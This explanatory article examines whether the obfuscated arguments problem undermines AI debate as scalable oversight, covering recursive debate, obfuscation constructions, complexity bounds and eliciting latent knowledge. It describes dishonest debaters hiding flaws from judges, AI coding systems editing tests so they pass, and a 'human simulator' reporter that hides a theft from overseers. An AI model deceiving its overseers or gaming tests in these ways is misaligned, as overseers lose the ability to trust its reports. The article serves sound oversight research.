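# Whether the obfuscated arguments problem dooms adversarial oversight of AI

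## How debate is meant to work, and what an obfuscated argument does to it

Debate, introduced in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is a proposed way of training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer before a weaker judge, either a human or a less capable model, and the developers reward whichever system persuades the judge. Researchers call methods for supervising AI systems on such tasks scalable oversight. Among these methods, debate is the main example of adversarial oversight, in which developers reward one AI for exposing faults in another's answer.

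In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with debate. A debater defending a wrong answer can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. This is called an obfuscated argument, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for it. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of the original hope for debate remains justified.

### Why anyone wants a debate

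Suppose a company is training an AI system to write software, and the system submits a change tens of thousands of lines long. An expert could score it by reading the whole change, but that takes days, and training needs a great many scores. A hurried reviewer will score by appearance, and the system will learn to write code that looks right. In *Writeup*, a report on research from late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers.

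Some evidence supports this worry. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass. In some cases, the systems then behaved dishonestly on tasks unrelated to code.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate would handle the same job. One AI writes the code change and defends it, while a second AI reviews it for flaws. The reviewer says that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coding AI answers by tracing the function through that input, step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, and says that the library function behaves differently than the coding AI claims. The coding AI cites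 the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented.

At that point the human judge looks up a version number. The judge has not read the change and may not understand most of it, but can still award the debate to the right side.

### Following one branch

In a recursive debate, the defender of a claim breaks it into subclaims that together imply it, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The next round covers only that subclaim, which its defender breaks up in the same way. The rounds continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to decide, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

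Barnes and colleagues give a toy example. The dishonest debater, who argues for a wrong answer, claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. Asked to say how the nine are divided, it claims that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater, who argues for the correct answer, objects that there are only four. Pressed again, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes from 6 to 10, and the honest debater says there is one. The judge now has only those five numbers to check, and only 7 is prime.

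The judge could have counted the primes in a range this small without help, but Irving and colleagues apply the same game to ranges that nobody could count by hand. There are about a trillion whole numbers below 2^40. Each round halves the range in dispute, so forty rounds narrow the debate to a single number. The judge has to do some addition along the way and then check whether that number is prime.

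A debate can check the sum of a trillion numbers by following a single path of forty steps, because if the total is wrong, the sum given for at least one half must be wrong too. An honest opponent picks the wrong half, then the wrong half of that, and ends at a number that the dishonest debater has misreported. If the total is right, an honest defender reports each half correctly, so any path a dishonest opponent picks ends at a true statement. A debater that wants to win therefore does best to give the right total at the start.

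The judge's evidence comes entirely from the opponent's choice of where to attack. When a capable opponent passes over a subclaim, the judge can take that as a sign that the weak point is elsewhere. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but one game still gives a fair idea of who is stronger, because each player was looking for the other's mistakes. If the opponent chose its targets at random, the debate would sample one path from a trillion, and the judge would learn almost nothing from it.

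Irving and colleagues say debate succeeds if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the counting game, refuting a lie means knowing which half is wrong. Their formal result, which covers a very large class of problems, guarantees this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack.

### When the honest debater cannot find the error

The counting game breaks down when the debaters have limited abilities. Barnes and colleagues imagined debaters who can count exactly in short ranges and can only estimate in long ones, but who know the exact total for one long range. The dishonest debater adds one to that total. It estimates each half, finds how far the two estimates together fall short of the inflated total, and adds half the difference to each. Both halves now look about right. The honest debater has no better estimates, so in each round it has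 to guess which half contains the surplus. If the long range consists of 1,024 short ones, and the estimates are good enough that only one of the final counts is wrong, the honest debater must guess right ten times in a row, a chance of 1 in 1,024.

A year later Barnes and Christiano described the general pattern. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. A small number of bad steps make the argument invalid, but the argument is so large that no simple search is likely to find one. Since neither debater knows where the bad steps are, the honest one can only answer that each step has a small chance of being flawed. Irving and others had recognized years earlier that debate might fail when playing well requires an intractable computation. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people debating physics questions in ordinary language could often construct such arguments on purpose.

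In these cases, the dishonest debater does not know where the error is, so questioning it more closely would not reveal the location.

Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Suppose the debate is about whether it is prime. The honest debater says no and has a quick proof. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime, raising any smaller positive whole number to the power N − 1 and dividing by N leaves a remainder of 1. A computer can do this calculation for RSA-2048 in a moment, and for almost any starting number the remainder is something else. So RSA-2048 is not prime, but the calculation gives no hint of its factors.

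The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater only needs to rule out factors in that range. It picks a number X within the range and offers two subclaims, that no prime factor is below X and that none lies between X and the square root. RSA-2048 has only one prime factor in the range, so exactly one subclaim is false. Without the square-root limit, an X between the number's two factors would make both false. The dishonest debater sets X so that the smaller factor is as likely to lie below it as above it, and the honest debater cannot tell which subclaim is false. If it could reliably tell, it could factor the number by repeating the split on ever narrower ranges.

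So the honest debater guesses. The dishonest debater splits the chosen range again, and this repeats about a thousand times, until the range is short enough for the judge to check by division. Unless every guess was right, the judge finds no factor there, so the dishonest debater's last claim is true.

The illustration assumes that factoring RSA-2048 is out of reach. That assumption needs more caution at the end of 2026 than it did in 2020. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December, when the record was 896 bits. Stephen Weis of Anthropic had set that record in September with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. By a rough extrapolation, factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic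 systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, but did not name the systems.

Outsiders read the announcements differently. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the official wording that the problem is with 256-bit elliptic curves, a different family of cryptography, and that RSA "might" serve for the time being. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said that he had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. No public method factors RSA-2048, and outsiders can't say more than that. The point about debate would hold even if RSA-2048 were broken, because it needs only a search problem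 in which both debaters know a solution exists and neither can find it.

### The same trick in pure logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in propositional logic, where one can count the odds exactly. Let F be a false claim. The dishonest debater picks some statement A that neither debater can decide and that both think as likely true as false. It then offers two subclaims:

1. A
2. If A, then F

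Together the two subclaims imply F. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, subclaim 2 is false, and if A is false, subclaim 1 is false. There is always exactly one error, and it is equally likely to be in either subclaim.

Now the dishonest debater must be ready to defend whichever subclaim comes under attack. For subclaim 1 it picks a fresh undecided statement B and offers "if B, then A" together with "if (if B, then A), then A". For subclaim 2 it does the same with another statement, C. The nested form looks perverse, but there is a reason for it. When the statement under defence is true, both of its parts come out true as well, so the splitting adds no new errors. When the statement is false, exactly one part is false. After two rounds of splitting the tree has four leaves, and the truth of A, B and C determines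 which one is bad:

| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| true | either | false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |
| false | true | either | If B, then A |
| false | false | either | If (if B, then A), then A |

A dishonest debater can split a false claim into two subclaims, one of them false, and repeat the step as often as it likes. After k rounds of splitting there are 2^k leaves, only one of them false, so a random check finds it with probability 1 in 2^k. That is one in four after two rounds, 1 in 1,024 after ten, and about one in a billion after thirty. Because the debate follows a single branch, the dishonest debater has to write only thirty pairs of subclaims to reach that depth, while an honest debater with no better method than checking each leaf would face about a billion of them.

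This is bookkeeping more than a model of an actual debate, because a judge could not settle leaves made of statements that nobody can decide. Barnes and Christiano give a looser recipe for ordinary language. The debater finds a subclaim related to the answer they have to defend, one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must have enough substance to support the answer, and it must be something an honest debater might plausibly have said. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process to defend the subclaim. After many repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true, which is easy to defend, or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

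### What the judge sees

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example itself would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that proving a number composite is easy and that factoring it is hard. The judge would then give little weight to a failure to find a factor and much more to a failure to find a flaw in the short proof. A judge could also learn to distrust arguments that work by splitting a huge search in half. Barnes and Christiano were worried about flawed arguments with no such recognizable feature, like the incorrect proofs that mathematicians have accepted for years at a time.

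In the reverse situation, an honest debater defends a correct answer with an argument of a thousand steps, every one of which the conclusion needs. The dishonest debater, now the critic, says that there must be a flaw somewhere but that it cannot say where. An honest debater says the same thing when it faces an obfuscated argument.

Suppose the judge has time to check only twenty steps. All twenty will be correct in the true argument, but also 98 times out of 100 in an obfuscated argument of the same length with one bad step. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, a defender who says a flaw is too unlikely to worry about, and a critic who says a flaw is likely enough to undermine the conclusion.

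Obfuscation threatens fragile arguments, in which a single error can overturn the conclusion, rather than long arguments in general. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If a debater says that 50 do, one misreported paper is enough to overturn the conclusion, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. If the debater says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 are misreported, so a single random check has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie. Long conjunctive arguments are especially vulnerable to obfuscation because their conclusion fails if any step does.

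Theorists want a debate protocol to be complete, meaning that correct answers can win, and sound, meaning that wrong answers do not win. Li and colleagues use stricter definitions. Under theirs, a protocol is complete if an honest defender of a correct claim can always win, whatever the opponent does, and sound if an honest critic of an incorrect claim can win with overwhelming probability, whatever the defender does.

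If a judge trusts every argument in which the critic cannot show a flaw, long true arguments will win, but so will obfuscated ones, and the protocol loses soundness. Barnes and colleagues were using a rule of this kind when they first ran into the problem. A judge who instead rejects every long argument as soon as the critic says it must contain a flaw will stop the obfuscated ones, but the protocol loses completeness because true arguments of the same shape are rejected too. Either property is easy to get alone, since a judge who rejects everything, for example, never accepts a wrong answer. The obfuscated arguments problem is how to tell obfuscated arguments from long true ones, so that a protocol can have both properties.

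An honest defender might argue that a critic of this ability would have found any flaw by now. Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail. The claim may be false, the defender may not know whether it is true, or the defender may know it only through an intuition formed on many examples that it cannot pass on to the judge.

Otherwise the judge has to check enough steps to be likely to find any flaw, which for a fragile argument means checking most of them. Barnes and Christiano remark that anyone with that much computing power could skip the elaborate debate, have both debaters write out their whole proofs, and use a model trained to imitate a human checker to check every step.

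### What "dooms" could mean

The claim that obfuscated arguments doom debate can be taken in three ways, and the evidence bears on them differently.

Barnes and Christiano said that obfuscated arguments might be "an important quantitative limitation" of debate, but thought that debates might still let people verify arguments too large for an unaided human. The debate about the library version goes just as well as before if the reviewer knows where the bug is. To show that debate is worthless, a critic would have to show that training pushes debaters towards obfuscation so reliably that debates no longer expose even the flaws an honest debater could have found.

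Most of the technical dispute is about a narrower charge, that debate works only when a debater could write out a full argument in steps that the judge could check one by one. For the code change, a full argument would document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer each plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice" compared with recursive debate, in which the debaters spell out only the part in dispute. The judge might still save time by reading only the disputed steps, but the AI would have to produce all of them, and debate could not support an answer whose full argument is too long to write. According to Li and colleagues, researchers proved that debate works for certain limited classes of problems, but its original promise for highly complex ones "remained in doubt" until work in 2025 extended the guarantees.

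"Dooms" could also mean that debate alone cannot secure a system in the worst case, where a capable model searches for any question on which the judge will accept a bad answer. Irving and colleagues expected to need other methods alongside debate, for example against adversarial inputs and situations unlike those in training, and they warned that the training process might be unsafe even if the debaters it eventually produced were safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a structured argument for a system's safety would need if it relied on debate, including a protocol free of obfuscated arguments. Even if debate fails in the worst case, a developer could still have good reason to use it if another safeguard covers the questions on which the honest debater cannot find the flaw.

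## The case that debate can only certify what could be checked in full

Barnes and Christiano made this objection themselves, though they had helped raise the hope that debate could certify more. That hope came from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

### The original hope

For their formal result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI can give it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. It can answer still more if an opponent can object to the solution, and more again with each further round of reply and objection. If the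 number of rounds can also grow polynomially, a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

One such problem is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. The debaters repeatedly halve the process, as they halved the range in the prime-counting game, until they disagree about a single step. This works only if the judge can read a full description of the process's state at any one moment. If that description is too long, the debaters have to be vague, and a dishonest debater can exploit the vagueness.

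Barnes and colleagues met the same trouble in practice debates about physics. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone when challenged on the sinking, and the ice together with its air when challenged on the overflow. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a claim. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so a dishonest debater has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. In theory, cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, though the proof may be exponentially long.

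Applied to people, this would mean that debate could reward the right answer whenever there was an argument for it in which a person could understand each step, even if the argument had more steps than anyone could ever write. Barnes and Christiano, who never assumed that real debaters would have unlimited computing power, hoped that a trained model would have compact ways of thinking that could replace an enormous human explanation, and that the debaters could unpack only the disputed parts for the judge.

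### The retreat to MA

By the end of 2020 they thought this hope "overly optimistic". If the honest debater has limited computing power, they wrote, people can essentially trust only the conclusions it could verify with that power. In complexity theory terms, if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can decide only problems in the class MA, named for Merlin, who offers proofs, and Arthur, who checks them. A problem is in MA if Merlin can write a proof of polynomial length for every "yes", and Arthur, who may use random numbers, accepts a good proof more than two-thirds of the time and any proof of a false claim less than one-third of the time.

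For a question 100 symbols long, an argument of exponential length might have 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. An argument whose length grows as the cube of the question's length would have a million steps, which an AI system could write out.

A reader of the 2020 post suggested avoiding obfuscation by having both debaters write out a detailed argument in advance, in language the judge could follow. Each could then quote passages from the other's argument and demand the sentences that support them. Another commenter agreed that this would work and thought it close to how people would run debates in practice. But it takes as long as writing the whole argument, so it does not extend debate beyond MA.

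### What is left: doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that debate was still useful in the cases that remained. They treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers yes-or-no questions without revealing how it reached the answer. The task is a procedure in ordinary language, and some of its steps call for human judgement. In the simplest version, which uses cross-examination, the defender carries out the procedure and writes down all T steps. The critic names one step it thinks is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the few earlier entries it depends on, and consults a person if the step was a matter of judgement.

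For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the judge needs the same number of human answers however large T is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because the critic can redo every step and will find the first one that goes wrong.

During the debate, the debaters predict what a person would say at each step, and only the judge actually asks a person. The theorem therefore requires debaters that can accurately predict human judgement on any question that comes up, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

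The motivating example is a legal contract. Companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas, so every passage has to be right, but nobody can afford to have lawyers read a whole contract for each training example. With this protocol, the judge would read a small number of sentences regardless of the contract's length. The procedure doesn't have to be given in advance. The defender can propose a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out, and the critic can attack any part. The protocol only requires that people could have checked the whole thing, given enough time.

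Human judgement is also noisy, so debate needs more of it. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear flaws. For each study, the defender states the probability that a person would call it flawed. If the defender says three-quarters and the critic objects, the judge asks a panel of people about that one study and checks whether about three-quarters of them call it flawed.

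Small misstatements of this kind can add up over a long procedure, so the theorem needs a limit on how far they can move the result. If a shift of one percentage point in the judgements can move the probability of the final answer by at most K points, the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K squared. When K is fixed, that number does not grow with the length of the argument. In the worst case K is as large as T, and the judge would do better to check every step. The constants are also large, so even when K is 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million human answers about the disputed step. The proof was meant to establish how the number of answers grows, and a practical version would need far fewer.

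The losses since 2018 therefore affect the AI's work much more than the human's. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. For a question a million bits long, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits of the question and the debate combined, and this holds for nearly every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The paper leaves open whether the judge can read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited. Doubly-efficient debate comes close to this saving for the human, but a debater still has to produce all T steps of the computation.

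### A trillion steps or two million

One objection is that an AI's reasoning need not break down into steps that people can check. The extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard assumption in computer science, counts against the strongest version of this objection. It holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown (quantum computers may be an exception), and both human judgement and AI reasoning are computations. But a polynomial slowdown can still make checking impossible in practice. If n steps for the AI became n^100 steps for a person, ten AI steps would become 10^100 human steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

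An extension of the model from 2024 can be used to quantify the loss. It gives the debaters a second oracle, which represents whatever a trained AI can judge in a single step. This debater oracle can answer some questions that people cannot, and it can return "I don't know". Suppose the AI solves a problem in t of these steps, and each unpacks into t smaller steps that a person could check. The full argument then has t squared steps.

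Recursive debate seems to need only 2t steps. The defender writes out the t AI steps and the critic disputes one. The defender breaks only that step into t steps a human can check, the critic picks one of those, and the judge checks it. If t is a million, the full argument has a trillion steps and the debate has two million. At a million steps a second, the full argument would take eleven and a half days and the debate two seconds. If each of the smaller steps had to be broken into t more, the full argument would take over 30,000 years and the debate three seconds.

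The shortcut depends on the critic knowing which step to dispute. Suppose the debater oracle would return "I don't know" to all million questions. A dishonest defender can still give a confident answer to each one, chosen so that the conclusion follows and exactly one answer is wrong. For example, to defend the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime, it can divide the possible factors up to the square root into a million ranges and declare that none of them contains a factor. The critic can guess which answer is wrong, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, or have every step unpacked, which brings the total back to a trillion.

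If the debaters know the answers to the AI steps, the recursive debate works as planned and the two million steps are enough. But obfuscation removes the assurance that a defender who answers a question confidently knows the answer.

One attempted repair tests whether the defender knows what it claims to know. In the factoring case, the critic chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the defender which ranges contain a factor of the product. The critic knows the answer, so it catches a defender that bluffs. But the copy may notice that the number differs from the one in the debate and admit ignorance only about the test number. For some problems, nobody can prepare such a test at all. Suppose the question is whether some input makes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, return one particular value. To create an example with a known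 solution, the critic would have to solve a puzzle of the same kind.

### What an expert knows and cannot write down

People who hold that debate is confined to full arguments think this limit matters in practice. Barnes and Christiano expected readers to find the discussion of MA academic, and replied that the limit had caused serious trouble in their debates between people. They argued that the questions on which experts are justified in being 90% confident far outnumber those on which they could, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that supports that confidence and that a layperson could check at every step.

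In one physics question from the debate experiments, an ice cube with a big air bubble inside floats in a glass of water, and the debaters have to say what happens to the water level once the ice has melted. A physicist can answer almost at once. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, so the level stays the same. The argument takes only two steps because the words "displaces" and "weight" stand for a lot of physics. A layperson who doesn't have those concepts needs each one explained, and the dishonest debater can dispute every part of the explanation.

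The honest side set out its case on two such physics questions as a tree of claims, and less than half of each tree took about 30 claims. On another question, about three icebergs, it took more than 20 claims to bring just one branch down to something the judge could decide. The honest debater would probably have lost if that debate had gone to one particular claim. Repairing that claim would have required going back to account for all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

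The judge also had to be very sure of each small claim. At the ends of the two half-finished trees, the widest gap between the two sides' probabilities was about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to prefer the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. If an argument needs 30 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74%. Matching the expert's 90% would require about 99.65% certainty in each claim.

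The expert also can't always say why the concepts deserve trust. A physicist may have learned from hundreds of problems that one way of setting up a question stays clean and another gets messy. That experience is good evidence for the physicist, but it does not break into steps that someone else could check. (Eliciting latent knowledge is a harder problem, in which there may be no human-readable argument at all for what a model has learned.) Barnes and Christiano concluded that there are many important decisions debate cannot verify. An AI system that recommends a merger or a medical policy may likewise have good grounds for its advice but no full argument of a practical length.

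This judgement is based on experience rather than a measured frequency. The evidence comes from physics problems that the researchers picked because they confused judges and no simple argument settled them. The honest debaters were also working out their explanations as they went. An AI that has practised explaining physics to laypeople a million times might find much shorter argument trees, though Barnes and Christiano allowed that it might also be better at building obfuscated arguments.

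### How much follows

The obfuscated arguments problem does not prove that debate can only certify what could be checked in full. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they "can't see a way to distinguish" certain obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and offered the complexity class MA as an analogy. But they made an exception for large arguments robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws, so even the first statement of the problem did not limit debate to arguments that somebody had checked in full.

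*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan about a single AI that tries to convince a checker without an opponent. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the checker has to verify every answer, so no efficient method covers all cases. The paper also shows that spot checks are enough if the result would hold even if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. When it would hold with 1% of them wrong, the checker needs on the order of a hundred spot checks, however many answers went into the result.

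They argue that it is natural to require this kind of robustness, since people make mistakes. Human error also weakens the ideal of checking in full. If people misjudge one step in a thousand, checking a million steps produces about a thousand wrong verdicts, and an argument that needs every step is no safer after the check than before. Asking several people and taking the majority verdict would help, but it would take several times as much work. Some work is fragile by nature, though, and human fallibility doesn't make it robust. One comma in a contract, for example, can cost millions.

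The closest thing to a theorem that debate can only certify what could be checked in full came from Li and colleagues in October 2026. They consider an argument laid out as a tree, with human judgements at the ends of the branches, and ask how many of those judgements the honest critic and the judge must together look up to tell a true conclusion from a false one. A tree three levels deep in which every claim rests on 99 subclaims has 970,299 such judgements. If every subclaim must hold, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time has to look up at least 776,000 of them, or four-fifths. If each claim needs only a majority of its subclaims, and two-thirds of them support it, the minimum falls to about 50.

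This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human answer for the same tree. The critic in that protocol still has to work through all 970,299 ends by predicting what people would say, and the new result counts those predictions too. So for a fragile argument, the honest side's work must grow in proportion to the size of the full argument, even if the human's does not. Robust arguments don't require this, and prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had already used that fact to handle arguments too long for the debaters to write out.

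The lower bound depends on Li and colleagues' treatment of human judgement as a black box, which means that nobody can learn anything about the end of a branch except by asking. Mathematicians have overcome similar limits by using what is inside the box. The classical theorem that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of anything in PSPACE relies on the internal structure of the computation, and it fails when part of that computation is a black box. Chen and colleagues need only one question to the oracle if it is a low-degree polynomial, a form one can give to a database but hardly to a person's opinion. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the equivalent for human judgement, because it would mean reading the code that a person runs on.

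They mention that another possible way out is to use the critic's own ability to solve the problems that the defender can solve. In their protocol, the critic understands how the argument fits together but need not know whether any subclaim is true. An honest debater with extensive knowledge of physics would often know more than that. It might suspect the third branch because arguments with a similar structure have failed before, and the lower bound does not apply to a critic whose suspicions tend to be right.

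## The case that debate leaves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

An honest debater whose suspicions tend to be right can pick the correct branch to dispute, but it may have nothing to show the judge that supports those suspicions. This matters because Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to do more than check long arguments. They wanted a training method that would favour the correct answer whenever a model could efficiently find it, so that people could learn anything the model knew. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at Anthropic, Bowman expresses a related hope that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, it will rest on a setting in which a human "fully understood why that answer is correct".

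The objection is that debate cannot elicit much of what models know, because they did not arrive at it by argument. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such knowledge when people cannot check the report.

### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond, to explain the problem. A camera films the diamond, and an AI system operates the building's many defences. The system includes a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video scores best.

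Some sequences of actions produce a video that shows the diamond in place when it has been stolen. They might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and they are too complicated for people to follow. Yet the predictor's computation must have included the screen, because otherwise it could not have predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond after the theft. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the screen. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs of it, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions.

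An obvious remedy is to add a second output, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully on hard ones. But two different reporters would score perfectly in training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever the person would be right. When a screen hides a theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the people labelling the simple cases make any mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

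Debate has the same weakness when the debaters cannot show the judge the decisive evidence. Training rewards the answer the judge accepts, so in those cases a debater does best by predicting what the judge will believe.

### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano connected obfuscated arguments with this kind of knowledge a year before the vault example appeared. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or computation, and the other is to generalize from data, as in recognizing a pattern. The argument from there to ELK has six steps:

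1. A trained model knows some things by reasoning and others by generalizing from data.
2. Debate can support only what a debater can lay out as an argument.
3. When a model knows an answer by learned intuition, any argument that a person could follow may be very long and may use concepts foreign to the model's own.
4. The model's concepts then give it no help in finding errors in such arguments. It cannot locate the flaw in an opponent's obfuscated argument, and it cannot show that it would have noticed a flaw in its own.
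5. The debate therefore leaves the question open, and a judge who accepts the model's answer anyway is trusting the intuition itself.
6. That trust is safe only if people can tell that the model is reporting what it has learned and not what they are inclined to believe. Ensuring this is ELK.

Barnes and Christiano's original account of obfuscated arguments states the first five steps most clearly. They wrote that to supervise AI systems whose decisions debate cannot verify, people must either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or be able to "trust the representations or heuristics that our models learn". The sixth step comes from combining this with the vault example, which shows what can go wrong when people trust a model's learned picture of the world without checking it.

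Barnes said in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) that debate would need "another piece" before people could know everything a model knows. For example, one debater might have found that thinking about energy works better than thinking about forces on a certain kind of physics problem, while its opponent claims to have found the opposite.

In principle, the debaters could debate the record of how often each rule worked. They would keep halving the training data, as in the prime-counting game, until they reached one example the judge could check. But an efficiently trained model retains the rule without the record, so the honest debater can again only guess which half to dispute.

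Checking at random is sometimes good enough, because it often exposes large exaggerations. If people can state the intuition as a rule and test it on its own, they can try it on a few hundred old problems chosen at random, which is enough to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. This test doesn't work when the intuition is tied to everything else the model has learned and nobody can state it separately.

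### A language learned from text alone

*"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* (Christiano, 2020) gives an example of such knowledge. Suppose people have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but no translations between them and no bilingual speakers. They train GPT, OpenAI's text-predicting model, on both, and it becomes fluent in both. It should then be able to explain Klingon sentences in English, at least roughly. For example, it might explain that a word names a small animal, probably something like a frog. But people can't tell which of two explanations is better, so they can't reward the model for giving the better one.

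Two debaters might disagree about the word "qapla", with the honest one saying it means "great success" and the dishonest one saying "minor success". Neither can easily split the disagreement into simpler questions. They could quote phrases that contain the word, but each phrase is weak evidence, so they would have to average over many. They would also have to agree on what the rest of each phrase means, which may be just as hard. The honest debater may not even be able to find the phrases, just as someone who translates well from Spanish does not remember every document that shaped their sense of a word. The model may therefore translate "qapla" correctly but be unable to argue for its translation.

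Spot checks can handle what looks like a robust argument, such as an average over many phrases, only if the judge can decide each sampled case. Here, each case depends on other words in dispute. If the honest debater quotes a phrase in which a general shouts "qapla" after winning a war, the dishonest debater can answer that the word translated as "war" means "skirmish". A debater prepared to defend a whole false dictionary can make every phrase fit a false translation in this way.

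Consistency checks between the two languages have a similar problem. *Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2017) describes earlier systems that learned partly from unmatched text, by making sure that translating a sentence into the other language and back reproduced the original. Those systems still needed tens of thousands of matched sentence pairs. Without any matched pairs, a translator that swaps the words for "great" and "minor" in both directions would always pass the test.

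Christiano chose translation because it is a mild case of a problem he expected to become common. People wrote nearly everything that GPT learned from, so for most subjects a developer could in principle hire a judge who knows as much as the model. Models that search over plans, or that write code and learn what works, will acquire knowledge that no person has had. Such a model might report an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. A company that ignores the advice may fall behind its competitors, but if it follows the advice, it can judge the model only by measured results, like the vault's owner, who sees only what the camera shows.

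### Learning the prior

Christiano's proposal for filling this gap was first called "learning the prior" and later imitative generalization. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation*, explains it with photos of dogs. The developers have one set of photos labelled by breed and a second set without labels, and the people who will label the second set know nothing about breeds. Every husky in the first set is on snow, but some in the second are on grass.

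Ordinary training may produce a model that calls any picture with a lot of white at the bottom a husky. That rule fits the labelled photos just as well as the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. People who have seen dogs before would find the wolf rule far more plausible, and imitative generalization is designed to use that judgement:

1. A search procedure proposes a written guide to recognizing breeds, called z.
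2. People judge how plausible the guide is before they see how well it fits the photos. This is its prior probability.
3. For each labelled photo, people assume that the guide is right and judge how likely it makes the known label.
4. The procedure searches for the guide with the highest value of log Prior(z) + the sum, over all labelled photos, of log P(label | photo, z).
5. People use the winning guide to label a sample of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

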